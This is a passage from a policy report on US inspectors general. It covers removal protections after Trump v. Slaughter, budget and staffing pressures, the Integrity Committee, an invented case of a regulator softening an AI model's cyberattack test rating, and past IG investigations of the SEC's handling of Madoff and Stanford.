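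According to press reports, the acting IG of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, was forced out in November 2025. The agency is on the better-protected side of the table above, but a presidential appointment protects the office only while an appointee holds the post.

Piper reports in *Weakening the watchdogs* that 32 per cent of Senate-confirmed IG posts were vacant when Trump took office, and over 70 per cent were vacant by the time his 2027 budget came out. The 2022 law requires the President to explain long vacancies to Congress, but it cannot make him nominate anyone.

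The 90-day requirement also has a weakness, because it depends on OIG staff being career employees. The Congressional Research Service cites reports from June 2026 that some OIGs now have political appointees in management posts. After 90 days there, such an appointee could meet that part of the test for becoming acting IG.

### Fixed terms

Only two statutory IGs serve fixed terms. The Postal Service IG serves seven-year terms and can be reappointed without limit, while the Capitol Police IG can serve up to three five-year terms. All the others stay until they resign, retire or lose the job.

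A fixed term lets a new President or agency head replace an IG when the term ends, without a dismissal. It also limits how long an IG can grow comfortable with the agency, which is a risk if capture works partly through familiarity. Allowing reappointment is a weakness, because an IG who wants a second term has a reason to go easy on the agency in the last year of the first. A single long term would avoid that, but each expiry creates another vacancy, and recent Presidents and Senates have been slow to fill vacancies.

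### What survives *Trump v. Slaughter*

President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed this only for cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the President, six to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one President, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him, and he can ensure this only if he can remove them at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the heads of independent commissions.

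The three dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the founding generation disagreed about it. They also objected to the special treatment of the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Fed's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

The administration makes a similar argument for control over IGs. Voters can hold an elected President responsible for the executive branch only if he can choose who runs it. An IG directs armed agents, issues subpoenas and decides whom to investigate, and could abuse those powers if accountable to nobody. Soskin supports the President's right to remove any IG at any time, despite having been dismissed himself. The White House also called the dismissed IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", but gave no evidence specific to any of them. Trump told reporters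 that he did not know them.

The constitutional argument is therefore much stronger than the argument for these particular dismissals. Its weakness is that IGs do not make policy. A President can carry out his whole programme while an IG criticises it, and to hold him responsible, voters need someone to tell them what his agencies are doing.

*Slaughter* did not concern IGs, and the Congressional Research Service considers its effect on them unclear. The effect is likely to differ for notice rules, for-cause protection and fixed terms.

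A notice rule lets the President remove anyone for any reason, as long as he states the reason and waits. Reyes treated the breach as a violation of a statute, not of the constitutional structure. The Supreme Court has also never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, though those procedures govern how agencies work, not whom a President may dismiss.

However, the government told Reyes that the Inspector General Act was an "unconstitutional intrusion" on the President's powers, according to Law&Crime, a question she did not need to decide. Soskin quotes the Supreme Court's 2024 statement that Congress may not regulate the President's power to remove executive officers he has appointed. Thirty days is also a long time for an official the President distrusts to keep access to sensitive files.

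The duty to give reasons looks more likely to survive a court challenge than the duty to wait. If a court struck down the waiting period, Congress could still ask for an explanation on the day of the dismissal. It would lose the chance to object beforehand, but the public would learn why the IG was dismissed.

**For-cause protection.** Whether Congress can require cause for removing an IG depends largely on whether the IG is a "principal" officer, who answers directly to the President, or an "inferior" officer, who works under another official. After *Slaughter*, Congress can probably no longer give this protection to principal officers who wield executive power. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which concerned a naval cadet engineer, the Court held that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers when it lets department heads appoint them.

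Soskin argues that IGs are principal officers and thinks they need that status to be effective. In 1994, a federal appeals court described the agency head's supervision of an IG as "nominal". Unlike Soskin, the dismissed IGs argued that the law should class them as employees. Their critics can point out that agency heads have little power to direct them. The more independent an IG is of the agency, the easier it is to argue that only the President is in charge and may therefore dismiss the IG at will.

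DFE IGs fit *Perkins* better, because heads of agencies appoint them. In July 2026 Judge Michael Nachmanoff ruled that *Perkins* was still good law after *Slaughter*, in a case brought by Mary Comans, the dismissed chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, think he was right, because a protected inferior officer still has a boss who can overrule them and whom the President can dismiss.

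That argument is weaker for an IG, whose boss is not allowed to stop an audit. The government also reads *Perkins* as covering only officials with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. An IG makes no policy but runs an office and directs investigations. A defender of for-cause protection could add that the Court in *Slaughter* was concerned with agencies that regulate, judge or sue private parties, whereas IGs mainly examine the government and make recommendations. But IGs do subpoena companies, and some of their agents can make arrests.

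Congress may be able to give job protection to the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission, whom the commission appoints, but not to the Treasury's, whom the President appoints. If so, anyone designing a new office would have to choose between an inspector general appointed from outside the agency and one protected from dismissal.

*Slaughter* has weakened the existing rules even for DFE IGs. The two-thirds vote was valuable partly because the commissioners were themselves protected from removal. The President can probably now replace them and wait for a new majority to remove the IG. The Fed is the exception, since its governors keep their protection.

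Courts are still deciding these questions for other officials. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, an opinion of 26 October, Furman (2026) considered whether Congress may limit the removal of federal prosecutors. Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, reported that in early December another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge to challenge a removal based on the President's constitutional powers. If the Supreme Court overrules *Perkins* in a case like these, for-cause protection for IGs would probably be invalid too.

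**Fixed terms.** A term that only limits how long an IG can serve should survive a constitutional challenge, because the President can still dismiss the IG earlier. If the term guarantees the full period, it amounts to for-cause protection and would be valid only if that protection is. Congress can therefore still use terms to rotate IGs, but probably not to protect those the President appoints from dismissal.

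### Who sets and releases the money

An agency that cannot dismiss its IG may still be able to weaken the office by underfunding it. Congress guards against this mainly by making budget disputes visible. The IG sends a budget request to the agency head, who sends a figure to the President along with the IG's comments. The President's budget must show Congress both the IG's original request and the President's figure. The IG can tell Congress if the President's figure would "substantially inhibit" the IG's work.

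Establishment IGs also have their own appropriation, which the agency cannot easily spend on something else. DFE IGs generally share their agency's account, so a commission that chooses its own IG may also find it easier to redirect the office's money. A regulator that wanted less scrutiny could appoint a cautious IG and keep the office's staff small, without interfering in any audit.

For 2027, Trump proposed cutting funding for Cabinet department OIGs by an average of 12 per cent from 2024 levels, with cuts of 28 per cent at Interior and Justice and 21 per cent at Commerce. The Transportation Department's OIG told Congress, in the words of the statute, that its 13 per cent cut would "substantially inhibit" its work. Congress had rejected similar requests before, and average funding had not fallen since 2024.

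The budget rules protected OIGs' funding but not their staffing. Average OIG staffing in Cabinet departments fell by 10 per cent in the administration's first year without any cut in funding. Piper points out that an administration can shrink an office through redundancies, paid departures and unfilled posts, none of which needs a vote in Congress.

The White House can also hold up money that is already available. CIGIE is funded mainly by contributions from its member OIGs, and its operating budget was only $15 million in 2025. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, declined to release CIGIE's funds for the new financial year. CIGIE shut down for more than a month, until it received money in November. Oversight.gov, which publishes IG reports, went offline, as did websites that CIGIE hosted for individual OIGs and some of the online forms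 for reporting fraud and abuse.

IGs had put many of their public services in one place to save money, so a single budget decision shut them all down. CIGIE has long asked Congress for a direct appropriation to replace members' contributions. That would simplify its finances, but it would not have prevented the shutdown, because the same White House office controls the release of appropriated money. Hosting the reports and complaint forms separately would help more. In July 2026 House Republicans proposed abolishing CIGIE.

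### Whether IGs are producing less

The Partnership for Public Service tried to measure the effect of all this in July 2026, and revised its analysis in August. It compared the reports that Cabinet department OIGs issued between October 2025 and March 2026 with their averages for 2020 to 2024. Its staffing figures came from the government's personnel office.

| Measure, for the average Cabinet department OIG | Change | Spread |
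|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | down 15% | 11 of 13 departments issued fewer; Education issued 66% fewer |
| Investigative reports | down 25% | 8 of 11 departments issued fewer; Housing and Urban Development issued 59% fewer |
| Staff, December 2024 to May 2026 | down 19% | Treasury lost 31%, Education 28%, Housing and Urban Development 25% |

The three offices that lost the largest share of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, each of more than 50 per cent. This makes sense because the law requires many audits but leaves most investigations, and most searches for capture, to the IG's judgment, so they are easier to drop.

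The figures have limits. They count reports, so a short review of one office counts the same as an audit of a national programme. The baseline includes the pandemic, when OIGs had an unusual amount of relief money to check. The most serious problem, which doesn't affect the staffing figures, is the government shutdown of October and November 2025. It lasted 43 days, nearly a quarter of the six months in question. The Partnership for Public Service allows for the shutdown when it discusses how late OIGs published their half-yearly summaries, but not when it discusses their output of reports. Some of the fall may therefore be temporary, and figures for a period without a shutdown would be a better test.

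The study also leaves out every independent regulator, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Fed and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so it cannot show whether IGs' oversight of those agencies has weakened.

### The case for concentrating on fraud

The administration wants IGs to spend more of their effort on fraud. An executive order of March 2026 set up a task force to eliminate fraud, with IGs among its members. Giving IGs a larger role in preventing fraud has support in both parties. Fraud in pandemic relief programmes convinced many people that it is better to stop a false claim before payment than to try to recover the money later, and the Biden administration had also involved IGs in designing anti-fraud controls. Congress made preventing fraud one of the IGs' purposes in 1978, and the savings are easy to explain to taxpayers.

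The first difficulty is that an IG who helps design a control may later have to audit it. The second is that investigators do much of the work against fraud, so a campaign against it would normally need more of them, but investigative reports fell the most in the Partnership's figures.

An IG with a shrinking staff and instructions to look for fraud is unlikely to notice when a regulator treats a company leniently, because this can happen without any public money going missing.

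### Who investigates a bad IG

IGs can also abuse their position by bullying staff, wasting money or suppressing a case. Their independence makes this harder to deal with, because an agency head who investigates an IG may be trying to stop an audit. Congress gave the job of investigating IGs to CIGIE's Integrity Committee, which consists of four IGs, an FBI representative and the head of the Office of Government Ethics. The committee handles non-criminal complaints against IGs and their senior staff, and the Justice Department handles criminal ones.

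The committee has no investigators of its own. If it decides to pursue a complaint, it asks another OIG to investigate and pays the costs. The committee then reaches its own conclusions and sends them to whoever appointed the IG, which is the President for an establishment IG and the head of the audited agency for a DFE IG. That agency head may welcome a reason to act against the IG.

GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) reports that the committee received 16,245 complaints from October 2020 to March 2025, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. Many complaints to any hotline are irrelevant, so the small share investigated does not by itself show that the committee failed. But a single programme manager decided which complaints were frivolous. The committee's rules called for a lawyer to check those decisions, but the lawyers stopped doing so in January 2021, so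 nobody knows how many serious complaints the committee missed.

The law sets a 150-day limit on these investigations, after which the committee must keep Congress informed. The five cases GAO examined closely took between 427 and 1,246 days, though GAO chose them for variety, so they may not be typical. The OIGs doing the work failed to send 37 of the 90 monthly progress reports they owed, and committee officials told GAO that they could not force the OIGs to send them.

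In four of the five cases, the committee's final report differed from the investigators' without a full explanation. In one, investigators found it more likely than not that the subject had abused their authority, but the committee decided, without giving a reason, that the evidence did not support the charge. The committee may have been right, but readers could not tell whether it had reviewed the evidence carefully or was protecting a colleague.

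CIGIE accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include bringing back the second check on frivolous complaints and explaining disagreements with investigators. These changes would make the committee more orderly, but it would still have IGs judging other IGs and would still borrow investigators from offices that have their own work to do. The Defense Department's OIG keeps a trained unit for complaints against senior officials. A small permanent staff of this kind would probably speed up cases more than another deadline would.

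Soskin objects to the committee for a different reason. He thinks it gives investigative power to a council of IGs that the President, and through him the voters, cannot control. Moving the work into the White House would solve that problem but create a worse one, since a President could then open an inquiry into any IG whose reports he disliked. The committee's slowness makes this alternative look better than it is. A three-year investigation weakens an IG even if the complaint is false, and if the complaint is true, the agency has to keep a bad IG for those three years.

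## Investigating the regulator, from complaint to follow-up

Nearly all of an IG's powers are powers to find things out. An invented case shows how far they go.

A government agency tests AI models before developers release them. In March it gives a new model 20 cyberattack tasks on a simulated network. Under the agency's written test plan, a model that completes at least half of the valid tasks gets a "high" risk rating. The evaluators' draft of 3 March records 14 successes out of 20 and a "high" rating. On 5 March the developer's head of policy phones the agency's director. On 12 March the agency publishes a report with 8 successes out of 20 and a "moderate" rating. An evaluator tells the department's IG that the director softened the result to please the developer.

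### Taking the complaint

The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, which contains the Inspector General Act, lets an IG investigate an employee's complaint about a violation of law or rules, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a serious danger to public health and safety. The evaluator's complaint would count as an alleged abuse of authority.

The word "may" lets the IG decide whether to investigate. In October 2026 the Justice Department's IG declined to investigate prosecutors who had charged the former Olympian David Hearn, according to CBS News' *DOJ's inspector general declines to investigate prosecutors* (2026). The IG referred the matter to another office in the department, and Hearn's lawyers complained that this office was largely gutted and lacked independence.

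The IG must not reveal an employee's identity without consent, unless disclosure is "unavoidable" during the investigation. Only a few people saw the draft of 3 March, so requesting that draft alone could expose the evaluator. Requesting the drafts of every test from the past year would make her harder to identify.

She could also complain anonymously, but *Do I need to disclose my identity?*, a guidance page on Oversight.gov, warns that the office then cannot ask for more information or report back, and that a retaliation claim becomes difficult. Investigators will need to contact her several times in a case this technical, so giving her name in confidence is probably better.

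Managers may not punish an employee for complaining to the IG unless the employee knew the complaint was false or did not care whether it was true. If they do, the IG can investigate but cannot penalize them. It must describe the retaliation, and any penalty the agency imposed, in its half-yearly report to Congress.

At the first interview, investigators should separate what she saw from what she inferred or was told. She saw two versions of a result, but she may know about the phone call only from a colleague.

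### Choosing the kind of inquiry

Her complaint calls for an investigation, because it concerns one official's conduct, and also for an evaluation, because it raises doubts about how the agency changes results after developers object.

The order matters because an evaluation starts with written notice to the agency, which would give the director time to tidy the files. Joseph Cuffari, the IG of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told Congress in a March 2026 letter that his office begins every audit and evaluation by informing the agency in writing of the subject, scope and objective (letter attached to Peters, 2026, *DHS GC Percival Letter*).

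The IG should therefore investigate the March result first, then evaluate a sample of the agency's other tests. The evaluation is worth doing even if the director is blameless. It is also more likely to become public, because IGs must post audits and evaluations online but can close an investigation of an individual without publishing it.

### Securing the records

The U.S. Code gives an IG "timely access" to all the agency's records on its programmes and operations. The only general exception is when a law expressly mentions the IG and limits the IG's access. A confidentiality agreement between the agency and the developer is not such a law, so the director could not use it to keep the test logs from the IG.

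Investigators should copy these records before they interview the director:

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Test plan, with its edit history | Whether the rating rule existed before the test, and whether anyone changed it |
| Raw logs of every run | What the model did, on what date and in which version |
| All drafts and reviewers' comments | Who changed the result, and whether doubts arose before 5 March |
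| Phone logs, calendars, emails and chat messages | Who spoke to the developer, and what happened in the following week |
| Files on other developers' tests | Whether the agency treats similar objections in the same way |

Federal law also protects the records. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted in a November letter to the DHS secretary that an official who wilfully and unlawfully destroys or conceals a federal record faces up to three years in prison. Agency heads must also keep "adequate and proper documentation" of decisions. If nobody wrote down why the rating fell from "high" to "moderate", the IG can report that failure without knowing anyone's motive.

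The developer has its own record of the call. An IG can subpoena documents, data and physical objects from a company, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. But the IG cannot subpoena a federal agency, so getting the agency's files depends much more on the agency's cooperation.

An agency can hinder its IG by restricting access to information. In the letter that Peters attached, Cuffari listed 11 cases in which DHS had blocked or restricted his office's access. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, had cut his office off from an enforcement database it had used for about ten years. The Transportation Security Administration supplied extracts from its passenger-screening database but refused direct access, so his staff could not check whether the extracts were accurate. The same problem could arise with the AI test. If the agency chose which logs to hand over, the IG could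 not tell whether someone had run the tasks again and discarded the result.

The department's general counsel wanted Cuffari to justify his requests under "six distinct variables", none of which comes from the Inspector General Act. Kristi Noem, then secretary, denied blocking him and said he only had to provide details. A department has good reason to restrict sensitive databases, but Cuffari feared that the details would reach people connected to a criminal investigation.

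In 2024 CIGIE's Integrity Committee found that Cuffari had abused his authority, mostly over an outside investigation of former employees who had questioned his qualifications (Government Executive, *DHS implies it will stop certain oversight investigations, senator alleges*, 2026). That finding is a reason to check his account, but it does not change what the access law requires.

An IG who is unreasonably refused information must report the refusal to the agency head. Under a 2022 amendment, the IG must also tell Congress if the information has not arrived within 30 days of that report. Because the 30 days run from the report rather than the original request, an IG who reports a refusal within days leaves the agency much less time to delay. Cuffari's investigators asked for a counterintelligence database on 3 April 2025. He wrote to Noem about the access problems on 19 December and to Congress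 on 2 March 2026, eleven months after the request.

### When an agency head can stop the inquiry

Besides the Treasury Secretary and the Fed's chairman, the heads of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security can halt some of their IGs' inquiries. The Attorney General's grounds include undercover operations, confidential sources and continuing investigations, according to the U.S. Code. The Defense Secretary can halt an inquiry to protect matters such as operational plans and intelligence, but only if national security requires it. Congress may then wait two months for an explanation, because the Defense IG has 30 days to report the halt and the secretary has another 30 to give reasons.

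A DHS secretary who uses the power to stop an IG investigation must give the IG written reasons. The IG must then report this to the President and Congress and state whether he agrees. Cuffari, the DHS IG, wrote that no secretary had ever notified him of using this power. But Secretary Noem had asked him for a list of all pending matters, including criminal investigations, so that she could consider ending some of them.

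Senator Tammy Duckworth said the department's lawyers had also sent Cuffari's office unprompted reminders of the power, which she called an implied threat. The department answered that Congress had written the law and could change it, Government Executive reported. That is correct, but a reminder can discourage an IG without triggering any duty to explain. Congress found out about these reminders because Cuffari talked to a senator.

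A secretary with this power could plausibly use it in the softened-test case, because cyberattack test results may reveal sensitive methods. The choice of which department houses an AI agency therefore also determines how easily the department's head can stop an inquiry.

### Interviewing people

An IG can take evidence under oath. Investigators would normally start with the people who ran the test and leave the director until last, when they can compare the answers with the logs. They would want to know:

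- from the evaluators, whether anyone had doubted the tasks before the call, and who agreed to the change;
- from the engineers, whether they repaired any tasks and ran them again, and on which version of the model;
- from the director, what the developer asked for, what evidence it offered, who else advised on the change, and whether the two had discussed a job;
- from the developer's staff, whom they called and what they thought the agency had promised.

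Suppose the director resigns in April and joins the developer. The IG can still ask for an interview, but the former director can refuse. PEER, a group that supports public employees working on the environment, explains that the Inspector General Act authorises subpoenas only for documents. But the Defense Department's IG can compel testimony from people outside the federal workforce after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice.

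The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018) supported a bill to give other IGs the power to compel testimony, but the general law still lets them compel only documents. Compelled interviews could disrupt a criminal case, which is a good reason to warn prosecutors first but a weaker reason to let an official avoid questions by resigning. Until the law changes, investigators need to interview the director soon after copying the files.

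### Excluding the innocent explanations

The published report has six fewer successes than the draft. The director might say that the developer had found a fault in six tasks, where the model could open a file containing the answer. This would be a fair objection, because reading the answer does not show that a model can carry out the attack.

The IG then has to find out what the agency did about the fault. If engineers repaired the six tasks and reran them, and the model failed all six, the published figure of 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent, is correct and so is the "moderate" rating. If they threw the tasks out, the published figure wrongly counts six invalid tasks as failures. The correct figure would be 8 out of 14, or 57 per cent, and the rating should have stayed "high".

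The logs can probably settle whether the rating was right. They cannot show why it changed, so the IG has to check other explanations too:

- The developer may have submitted a newer version with better safeguards. The logs should identify the version, and the report should say which one the agency rated.
- A reviewer may have objected before 5 March. Dated comments would show that the change was already under way when the developer called.
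- The agency may have softened the public report for security reasons. In that case, a restricted version with the original result should exist.
- Every developer may get a chance to correct errors. The files should then show similar corrections for other companies, including some that made a rating worse.

Investigators should also ask whether anyone checked the other 14 tasks. A developer has an incentive to look for faults only in the tasks its model completed, because reporting a broken task that its model could not complete would not help it. If the agency examines only the faults that developers report, its results will shift in the developers' favour even if every correction is sound.

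### Technical help, and Laguarda's objection

To check the six tasks, an IG needs people who understand AI testing. The law lets IGs hire experts and pay outside bodies for studies, if they have the money. But rerunning the tests is close to the agency's own work. *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* (Laguarda, 2021) argued that IGs lose independence when their work overlaps with their agency's.

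The Inspector General Act does not define independence, so each IG decides what independence requires. Laguarda objects mainly to "parallel enforcement", in which an IG and the agency pursue the same target, often a company or a member of the public. One of his examples is the Transportation Department's OIG, which gave top priority to crimes that risk death or serious injury and said its investigations complemented the department's own enforcement. Laguarda considers this work important but thinks the department or federal prosecutors should do it.

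He sees a conflict of interest when an IG investigates alongside the agency it oversees, because Congress relies on the IG for a detached account of the same programme. Companies may have to answer two sets of investigators about the same facts, and employees may doubt that they can safely report the agency to the IG. He gives examples from ten agencies and wants IGs to adopt guidelines on when to take part. If necessary, he would have Congress amend the Act so that IGs do not ordinarily join such investigations.

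As with anti-fraud controls, an IG who had helped the agency design the 20 tasks would have a reason not to find them faulty.

Yet an IG who avoided all technical work would have to rely on the agency or the developer to say whether the tasks were sound. Investigators who have worked on safety cases also know what a competent inspector should notice. Laguarda quotes Alice Rivlin, a senior White House budget official, who in 1994 called IGs "agents of positive change" in their agencies. That view can lead an IG too far into management, but it reflects the fact that useful criticism requires knowledge of the work.

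Laguarda's objection is a strong argument against joint enforcement but a much weaker one against an IG using technical skill. An IG could pay an outside laboratory to rerun the six tasks solely to check the published result, and leave rating models and designing tests to the agency. The laboratory would need to have no ties to the developer and to have the version of the model that the agency tested. A company might well fight a subpoena for that version in court.

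### Three possible findings

| Finding | Evidence it needs | What the IG can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agency corrected a real error | Logs from before 12 March in which the model fails all six repaired tasks, and equal checks on the other 14 | Clear the director, and recommend a written record of such calls if there was none |
| The agency had no sound basis for the new rating, but the evidence does not show bad faith | Faulty tasks that nobody ran again, a wrong count and no written reason | Recommend a corrected rating and a rule for handling developers' objections |
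| The director knowingly softened the result for the developer | Messages or testimony that the director knew "high" was correct and changed it because the developer asked | Report the misconduct to the agency head, and any suspected crime to the Justice Department |

The unsupported rating is the easiest to prove, because the evidence is arithmetic and missing paperwork. The IG can still make that finding if the director has left and refuses to talk. Finding that the director acted knowingly takes much more evidence than a call followed by a change, and an IG who claimed more about motive than the evidence supports would give the agency an excuse to dismiss the error in the rating too.

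### Referring a suspected crime

An IG with reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law must report it "expeditiously" to the Attorney General. Softening a rating may not be a crime in itself, but destroying messages about it, lying to investigators or doing it in exchange for a job could be.

The IG cannot appeal if the Justice Department declines to prosecute, but it can continue its own work after referring a case. Federal courts have let IGs keep using civil subpoenas for administrative purposes after a referral, according to PEER.

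The Attorney General also controls IGs' police powers. The Attorney General may authorise agents of 25 OIGs listed in the U.S. Code, including those at Commerce, Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to carry guns, make arrests and conduct searches under warrant. Offices outside the list, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission's, must first satisfy the Attorney General that the lack of these powers significantly hampers them. The Attorney General can suspend the powers if an office breaks the guidelines, and no court can review that decision.

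### The agency's reply and publication

The agency can comment on the IG's findings and produce a rerun log that investigators missed, which a careful IG will want to see before publication. If no comment arrives within 60 days, the IG includes the report in a list for Congress, so the agency cannot block the report by not responding.

The IG sends any document with recommendations to the agency head and the relevant congressional committees, and must post it online within three days of giving the head the final version. If an audit or evaluation names a company, the company has 30 days from publication to submit a response, which the IG must attach to the report. A company that refused to help the IG loses this right, so the developer would have a reason to cooperate.

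The IG may not publish classified information, other legally protected secrets or details of a continuing criminal investigation. In the AI case, that rule could keep the attack methods out of the public version, but it should not normally keep out the dates, the count or the fact that the explanation is missing.

A report can also disappear before or after publication. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages at IGs' offices. In their half-yearly reports, IGs must describe each audit or evaluation they closed without publishing, but Congress then has to notice the entry and ask about it.

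### The seven-day letter and the semiannual report

If the developer were about to release the model based on a false rating, the IG could send a seven-day letter, an urgent report that the agency head must forward to Congress within seven days. The agency head may add comments but may not change the report.

The seven days begin only when the agency head receives the letter. An agency can delay the letter for months by withholding the logs, which the IG may need to judge how serious the problem is. The reporting section of the U.S. Code sets no penalty for a head who forwards the letter late, but it also does not allow anyone to withhold information from Congress, so an IG can brief a committee directly.

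The semiannual report is slower. It covers the six months to 31 March or 30 September, and the IG must finish it by 30 April or 31 October. The agency head then has 30 days to forward it to Congress, and the public may have to wait a further 60. If the AI agency refused to hand over its logs on 1 April, the refusal could reach Congress in this report as late as 30 November and the public on 29 January, even if everyone met their deadlines. But OIGs routinely post these reports on their own websites, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and Congress should learn of the refusal earlier under the separate 30-day rule on refusals.

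The report must describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the IG, including through the budget or by delaying access. It must also cover proven misconduct by senior officials, including whether prosecutors declined the case.

If the President removes the IG during the inquiry, the acting IG has 15 days to send Congress a list of the office's open work. A successor could still drop the AI case, but Congress would know it had existed.

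### Following up the recommendations

An IG cannot order the agency to correct the rating. The agency head must decide how to respond to each audit recommendation within six months of the report and complete any promised action within a year of the report. After that, the IG lists any unfinished action in each semiannual report. The rules setting these deadlines do not mention evaluations, but IGs also report open recommendations from evaluations. Oversight.gov has a public database of open recommendations.

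The law's definition of "final action" has a loophole. If managers decide that a recommendation needs no action, that decision counts as final action. The AI agency could reject a recommendation to record developers' calls, and the matter would be formally complete. The IG can tell Congress about a significant decision he or she disagrees with, but can do little more.

Congress has set a stricter rule for five financial bodies, including the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their heads must either act on deficiencies that the IG identifies or personally certify to both houses of Congress that no action is necessary or appropriate. A legislature that sets up an AI regulator could easily copy this rule.

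Agencies can also accept a recommendation and change very little. The AI agency might issue a policy requiring a written reason for every changed result, then ask the IG to close the recommendation. Before agreeing, the IG should pick ten tests completed under the new policy and compare their drafts, phone logs and published ratings. If results still change after calls that nobody recorded, the IG should keep the recommendation open.

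## What inspectors general found in financial regulators

The best-known IG investigations involve financial regulators, because a collapsed bank or fund leaves angry investors, large losses and a long paper trail. In 2009 and 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s IG investigated how the agency had missed two enormous frauds, and the Treasury's IG investigated how the department had mishandled two failing savings banks. In 2023, the Federal Reserve's IG investigated the Fed's supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.

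### Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones. After his arrest in December 2008, the SEC's chairman asked the agency's IG, H. David Kotz, to investigate why it had missed the fraud. Kotz's office reported its findings in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). Many people suspected that Madoff's connections had influenced the SEC. He had once chaired the Nasdaq stock market, and Eric Swanson, a former SEC assistant director, had been in a romantic relationship with Madoff's niece.

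Kotz found no evidence that any financial or other improper connection between staff and the Madoff family influenced the SEC's examinations or investigations of Madoff's firm. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that he reached the same conclusion about Swanson's relationship.

He did find that the SEC had received detailed complaints for years. It carried out three examinations and two investigations, but "a thorough and competent investigation or examination was never performed" (quoted in Corporate Law and Governance, 2009). Some staff were inexperienced or looked at too narrow a question, and they resisted whistleblowers' efforts to expose the fraud. The staff never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff was making the trades he reported.

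Kotz also hired outside specialists from FTI Consulting to assess the examiners' work, and the SEC Office of Inspector General published their findings in *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). This shows how an IG can hire technical experts without taking over any of the agency's own work.

The finding on influence does not rule out a connection, which Swanson plainly had. It also does not rule out what Kwak calls cultural capture, since inexperienced examiners may have trusted Madoff because of his standing. But incompetence explains the case better than capture does, because inexperience alone could have led examiners to miss the same checks, and nothing suggests that the securities industry wanted the SEC to leave a fraudster alone. The SEC responded with reforms, including a central system for handling tips.

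### Stanford

In the Stanford case, SEC staff recognised the fraud almost at once but could not get their colleagues to act. Robert Allen Stanford owned a bank in Antigua that sold certificates of deposit (fixed-term deposits that pay interest). His American firm, Stanford Group Company, recommended them to its clients. By the time the SEC sued him in February 2009, the bank had sold about $8 billion of the certificates. A jury convicted him in 2012.

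After the lawsuit, Kotz received complaints that the SEC's Fort Worth office had not pursued Stanford diligently until Madoff's scheme collapsed. He issued a first report in June 2009. Two senators asked for a fuller history in October, and he opened a second inquiry four days after the date of their letter. His staff searched more than 2.7 million emails from 42 current and former employees and took testimony, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of the SEC's Response to Concerns* (OIG-526, 2010).

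The SEC's first examination, in 1997, took six days of fieldwork. Stanford's bank was paying out between 11 and 13.75 per cent a year in interest and referral fees, supposedly from safe investments. The branch chief in charge thought the returns "absolutely ludicrous", and the SEC's tracking system recorded a "Possible Ponzi scheme". Examiners came to much the same view in 1998, 2002 and 2004, but only the enforcement staff could open an investigation. Meanwhile, the suspected fraud grew from $250 million to $1.5 billion.

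| Period | What examiners and outsiders reported | What the enforcement staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | The first examination led to a referral in September 1997 | Opened an inquiry eight months later, probably because another agency suspected money laundering, and closed it after three months |
| 1998 | A second examination found that the firm had almost no basis for recommending the deposits | Closed the inquiry, apparently without reading the examiners' report |
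| 2002 | A third examination found several violations, and an investor's relative wrote in with similar concerns | Opened nothing, and said it had referred the matter to the Texas regulator, though Kotz found no such referral |
| 2003 | Two more complaints arrived, one from an anonymous insider who described a "massive Ponzi scheme" | Decided to wait, and asked for another examination |
| 2004–05 | Examiners carried out a fourth examination solely to support a new referral | Rejected the case in March 2005, then sought a formal investigation in November under a new head |

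Kotz found no improper professional, social or financial relationship behind the enforcement staff's reluctance. He blamed pressure to produce "stats". Senior officials in Fort Worth believed Washington judged them by the number of cases they brought. One former manager said the message to staff was "I want numbers. I want these things done quick." A case against Stanford would be slow because his records were in Antigua and he refused to hand them over. Officials in Washington had also told the office to bring fewer Ponzi cases and more accounting-fraud cases.

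The new head of enforcement could have sued Stanford's American firm for recommending the deposits without checking them. She would not have had to prove a Ponzi scheme, but she did not consider suing, partly because nobody had told her that the firm was a registered investment adviser. She learned this in January 2010, while testifying to Kotz's investigators.

The repeated examinations may even have helped Stanford. His salespeople told worried clients that the SEC had given the fund "a clean bill of health". In a survey by a victims' group, about 95 per cent of 211 investors said knowing of an SEC inquiry would have affected their decision to invest. Their claim is plausible, though people who have lost their savings are likely to say this.

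The strongest hint of something worse concerns Spencer Barasch, who headed enforcement at the SEC's Fort Worth office until April 2005. He took part in six decisions not to pursue Stanford. Two months after leaving, he asked the SEC's ethics office whether he could represent Stanford, and it said no. In autumn 2006 he took the work anyway, and stopped when the office refused him again. He asked a third time in February 2009, just after the SEC sued Stanford. When investigators asked why he was so insistent, he replied, "Every lawyer in Texas and beyond is going to get rich over ..."

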